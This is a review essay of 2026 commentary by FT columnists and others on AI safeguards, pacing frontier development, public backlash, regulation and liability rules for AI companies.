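Sarkar (2026), in *Le aziende di intelligenza artificiale hanno speso troppo per fermarsi*, argued that AI companies had spent too much to stop and that the alarm would probably have few concrete consequences. Investors did not seem to expect a halt either, since C-Level's *Os dez dias que fizeram soar o alerta sobre IA* (2026) reported that they were keeping their billions in the industry.

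On 30 November Amodei gave figures for his proposal. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and will delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the news, so investors evidently did not think the promise would cost much.

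In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) thinks Anthropic is willing to slow down far too little. In September he had compared the industry to a driver doing 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He likened Amodei's plan to slowing to 50 when the only safe course was to stop. After seeing Amodei's figures, he changed the 50 to 85. Wolf's "right decision" could mean anything from a two-week wait to a halt lasting years, and these would need very different treaties.

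## John Thornhill and other FT columnists on control of AI

In September 2026, while Martin Wolf was calling for AI to slow down, his colleague John Thornhill argued that companies racing ahead without safeguards would slow its development. The Straits Times in Singapore published his column on 18 September as *Going faster will only slow AI down* (2026). Only the summary line and the opening are free to read, and they outline his case but not the safeguards he wants.

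### Thornhill's case for safeguards

Thornhill starts with two reasons for worry. AI companies admit to releasing powerful models that they "do not fully understand and cannot control", and a succession of former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind say these companies don't take safety seriously enough. The former employees have seen the companies from the inside, but the staff who worry most are the most likely to leave and speak out. The companies' own admissions are harder to dismiss, although describing a model as frightening can also help advertise it.

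President Trump said that the only control the AI industry needs is a "strong and smart (high IQ!) president". Thornhill attributes this claim to vanity. Relying on the president is also a poor safeguard because it depends on who holds the office.

According to the summary line, the danger is that without stronger safeguards "any disaster could trigger a furious public backlash and regulatory overreaction". Someone who cares only about innovation can accept this argument if they believe that safeguards make a disaster less likely, and that the rules politicians write in a panic would hold AI back more than the safeguards would. They don't have to believe that AI might cause human extinction, or even that safety matters more than progress.

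The argument is less persuasive to a single company. A backlash would hit the whole industry, while the profits from moving fast go to whichever company moves fastest, so each has a reason to leave caution to its rivals. The argument therefore supports rules that bind every developer better than it supports voluntary restraint. It also applies only to disasters that leave a public able to react, so the case for safeguards against the worst outcomes has to rest on the harm itself.

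### His earlier columns

Thornhill distrusted the companies from early on. A week after Ian Hogarth's essay on "God-like AI", Thornhill (2023) recalled in *Keeping ultra-intelligent machines docile is the challenge of our age* that the British mathematician I.J. Good had imagined, in 1964, a machine able to design an even more intelligent one. Good thought such a machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. The founder of a leading AI company had told Thornhill that it was no longer "absolutely crazy" to think artificial general intelligence possible by 2030.

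The column is mostly about a quarrel between two groups of critics. One feared superhuman machines, and its most extreme member, Eliezer Yudkowsky, wanted governments to consider air strikes on data centres that broke a ban. Thornhill called this sort of talk "hyperventilating". The other group, which included the researchers Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, said such fears distracted people from the harm AI companies were already doing. Thornhill thought policymakers had to take both concerns seriously but handle them differently. To deal with immediate harms, he wanted every regulator to enforce existing rules on human rights, privacy, data and competition, and consider how to update them. For the longer-term risks, he wanted a debate about "more radical approaches".

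Hogarth proposed an international agency modelled on Cern. Thornhill called it a smart idea and wrote that it would "nullify" the dangers of a private race, though he found it hard to imagine anyone creating such an agency quickly. But an agency alone would not stop private companies from racing. Hogarth's plan relies on a ban on building the same kind of AI systems anywhere else, which Thornhill doesn't mention.

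In an undated reprint of another column, Thornhill cites a Stanford institute's proposal for an expert review board. The board would set norms and agree rules on access before developers release foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products are built. He doubts that democracy will win its race with disruption without effective collective governance of these models. A board that sets norms is a much milder remedy than an international agency, but because the reprint is undated, it is unclear whether he was becoming more or less radical.

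In 2023 Thornhill thought it "madness" to rely on profit-driven companies alone to protect society, and in 2026 he still didn't trust them. His view had changed less than the evidence available to him. In 2023 he could quote Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, only on the danger that humanity would lose control "at some point". By 2026 he could write that companies were admitting they couldn't control models they had already released.

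The warning about a backlash was not new to the FT either. *Multiple red flags are not yet slowing the generative AI train* (April 2023), an FT piece reprinted in The Irish Times, predicted a "far fiercer public backlash" unless companies could prove that their models were designed to serve humanity's interests. It called for independent experts with the power to audit AI companies' algorithms and restrict their use. The reprint doesn't name the author, so it can't be treated as evidence of Thornhill's or the editorial board's views.

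### The prediction that safety rules will not come

The April 2026 FT column *It’s clear we won’t regulate AI for safety’s sake* takes a much bleaker view of what governments will do. The writer predicts that "a few AI labs will make the most consequential decisions about our future", or perhaps that the products themselves will. The republished text has no byline, and its author is unconfirmed.

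The column argues partly from history. The American scientist Eunice Newton Foote showed in 1856 that carbon dioxide could warm the planet, and British scientists showed in the 1950s that cigarettes cause cancer, yet governments were slow to act on either. They are only now starting to regulate social media, two decades after it arrived. These examples show that regulation often comes late, which is a serious problem with a technology that moves this fast, but not that it never comes. They also all involve slow harm. Governments moved faster on aviation, where accidents are sudden and visible, and agreed an international convention on air navigation in 1919, sixteen years after the Wright brothers first flew. If AI's first great harm is as sudden and visible as a plane crash, the backlash Thornhill describes is a better guide to how governments will respond than the history of smoking.

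The writer also thinks that people know too little about AI "even to push for regulating" it. The technology is developed secretively and changes quickly, and Amodei concedes that its own makers don't understand how it works. Many humanities academics oppose AI, but the writer suspects that some still dismiss it as "glorified autocomplete". Thornhill treats the same ignorance as a reason to pay attention. The two views are compatible, because ignorance can make safeguards more necessary while making it harder to organise support for them.

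The last obstacle the column describes is that technology companies act globally but states no longer do, so there is "no hope of global regulation of anything any more". Wolf was nearly as pessimistic in June, but he still wanted governments to try.

The April column makes no recommendation. It calls the long delays in regulating new technology "a libertarian's dream", but the writer doesn't seem to welcome them, and ends by comparing society to passengers in a self-driving vehicle going 300 miles an hour without seatbelts or headlights. A reader could accept every prediction in the column and still campaign for safety laws. Such forecasts can also help to bring about what they predict if they persuade people that campaigning is pointless.

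### How much the public cares

The column's main evidence that the public is barely engaged is that OpenAI's Sam Altman attracted a third as many Google searches in a month as the footballer Mo Salah. This is a weak measure, since people can worry about AI without looking up the head of an AI company. Another FT column without a byline, The Irish Times' *Why do politicians want AI to go faster?* (2026), included a better one the same month. It cited an American poll from that March in which 60 per cent of registered voters thought the use of AI was moving too quickly and only 6 per cent thought it was too slow.

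A poll like this shows what people think but not how much it affects their vote, so the April column could still be right that voters weren't pushing politicians to act. But there were signs of pressure by late May, when the FT opinion piece *How to close AI’s accountability loophole* reported that Andreessen Horowitz and its allies had put more than $100mn into political spending against state AI rules. Over $3mn of that was meant to defeat a congressional candidate who had co-written New York's safety law. The spending supports the April column's claim that companies fight any attempt at regulation. It also suggests that the companies thought the rules might pass.

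Camilla Cavendish, another FT columnist, wrote about public anger in the same month. Tax Research UK's *Should we live in fear of AI* (2026), a blog post of 24 May, says that Cavendish's column of the day before echoed other writers' points that people resent AI for disrupting the job market and creating uncertainty. The column is probably "The new Luddite movement", which QOSHE lists for 23 May with no author. According to its summary line, voters might take matters into their own hands if governments don't slow AI down. On this view, resentment over jobs could cause a backlash even without a disaster. That would weaken Thornhill's hope that safeguards can prevent a backlash, because safeguards against catastrophe don't help people who have lost their jobs.

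*Why do politicians want AI to go faster?* takes up this near-term harm. It accepts that AI may well raise productivity in some sectors but doubts that governments should speed it up. The share of people in the UK working in farming and mining fell from more than 14 per cent in 1920 to almost 1 per cent by 2016. In many trades that shrank gradually, older workers retired and younger ones never joined. But when Chinese competition hit American textile mills, the change came too fast for many workers to leave in time. The column cites the economist Eduardo Levy Yeyati, who argues that even if two economies end up with the same technology, the one that adopts it faster than its workers can find new jobs suffers permanent social damage.

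Wolf and Amodei wanted to slow the development of new models, whereas this column is about how quickly employers adopt AI. A pause in development would not stop a company from replacing its staff with existing models. The column proposes better safety nets and training, which would not stop an AI agent from breaking into a network. The author doesn't ask for a halt, and thinks people could cope with rapid change if they had more help and more say in it. Sarah O'Connor, an FT columnist who has written a book on the future of work, also believes people still have control over how automation shapes their lives, according to Engelsberg Ideas' *The real risk of AI* (2026).

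### What governments did after April

Taken literally, the April column's headline was wrong when it appeared, because California's safety law, SB 53, was already in force. The column mentions the EU AI Act as an exception and is correct that America had no federal law, but it omits state laws. Its stronger claim is that governments would have little effect on AI companies' decisions.

In early May, Olson's *‘Dangerous’ Mythos Is Showcasing London’s AI Skills* (2026) reported that Microsoft, Alphabet and Elon Musk's xAI had agreed to give American officials early access to new models for national security testing, and that the White House had dropped its light-touch approach and was looking at ways to set standards. In June, Trump signed his order on voluntary evaluations and then put Anthropic's newest models under export controls. By July, The Economist was worried about too much government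 power. In *America should not imprison frontier AI* (2026), it found it hard to imagine Trump giving up the "immense sovereign power" of controlling frontier models, and advised other countries to find ways around American export controls.

So the column was wrong to expect that governments would barely matter. It was more accurate about the kind of regulation, since neither the voluntary testing nor the export controls set a safety standard that every developer had to meet. Officials acted mostly in the name of national security, which overlaps with safety on cyber attacks but gives them no obvious reason to protect foreigners or slow American companies.

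The question remained open in the autumn. Vice-president JD Vance said that AI companies were "begging the government to regulate them", but TechRadar's headline on the remark (*AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance*) added that nobody seemed willing to slow the race. On 18 November, in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) described a "fragile consensus" in Washington and San Francisco for pacing AI development, but complained that no one knew what this would mean in practice. Leicht expects governments to try it sooner or later, and warns that without a workable plan they will adopt a flawed one. Thornhill has a similar fear of overreaction, but Leicht thinks the speed of progress could itself cause the alarm.

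### Armstrong on profit and liability

Robert Armstrong, who writes the FT's markets column Unhedged, had a more specific idea of what the rules should be. *AI companies are just companies* makes Thornhill's old complaint about profit-driven companies from an investor's point of view. The FT's Chinese site carries the piece in full, and Delfineo's *Thursday* (2026), a news digest of 30 April, names Armstrong as its author. The largest technology groups planned to spend more than $600bn on AI in 2026, and OpenAI had just raised $122bn in a single round. He argues that investors who put in that much will demand high returns and get rid of executives who are too cautious. Armstrong is sure that Amodei is sincere about safety but calls his words "just noise".

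Armstrong writes that when profit conflicts with a company's principles, "profit will win every time". This claim is either too strong or impossible to test. Anthropic had declined to release Mythos widely that same month, though a defender of the rule could say that caution was good for the company's reputation. Armstrong's argument about competition is more convincing. When Amodei called for a slower pace in September, he asked for limits that would also bind his rivals, as a chief executive would do if slowing down alone would hurt his company.

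Armstrong doesn't regret the profit motive, which he thinks usually serves the common good, but he wants the law to change what is profitable. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a critical reply to Amodei, Karpf (2026) similarly argues that technology follows the money and that regulation can redirect it.

Armstrong opposes protecting particular kinds of jobs, which he says always ends in paying people to be unproductive. He also rejects a single "monolithic" AI law and would write separate rules for physical, digital, psychological and financial harms. This approach suits fraud or harmful chatbots well, but is less suited to a loss of human control. An AI system that nobody can stop might cause all four kinds of harm at once, and a regulator responsible for only one might not foresee the danger.

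Above all, he wants to make companies liable for damage instead of relying on them to warn people about it. He suggests learning from how the law treats explosives, which are useful but inherently dangerous. American courts generally make a company that blasts with explosives pay for the damage even if it took every reasonable precaution. If they treated AI the same way, lawmakers wouldn't need to know which precautions work, and the developer, who knows most about the model, would have a reason to find out. This partly answers the worry in the April column that nobody knows enough to regulate.

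Armstrong also wants to rethink agency law, the rules on when one party is legally responsible for what another does on its behalf. Those rules assume that the agent is a person or a company, so they are hard to apply to an AI agent that makes a bad contract or breaks into a computer. Changing them could settle whether the AI's developer or its user has to pay.

He wants investors to have "skin" in the safety game. Limited liability protects them from the worst losses, so they would need to face the further penalties Wolf proposed in June, or the company would need to carry insurance. An insurer would then have to price a risk that the developers themselves say they don't fully understand.
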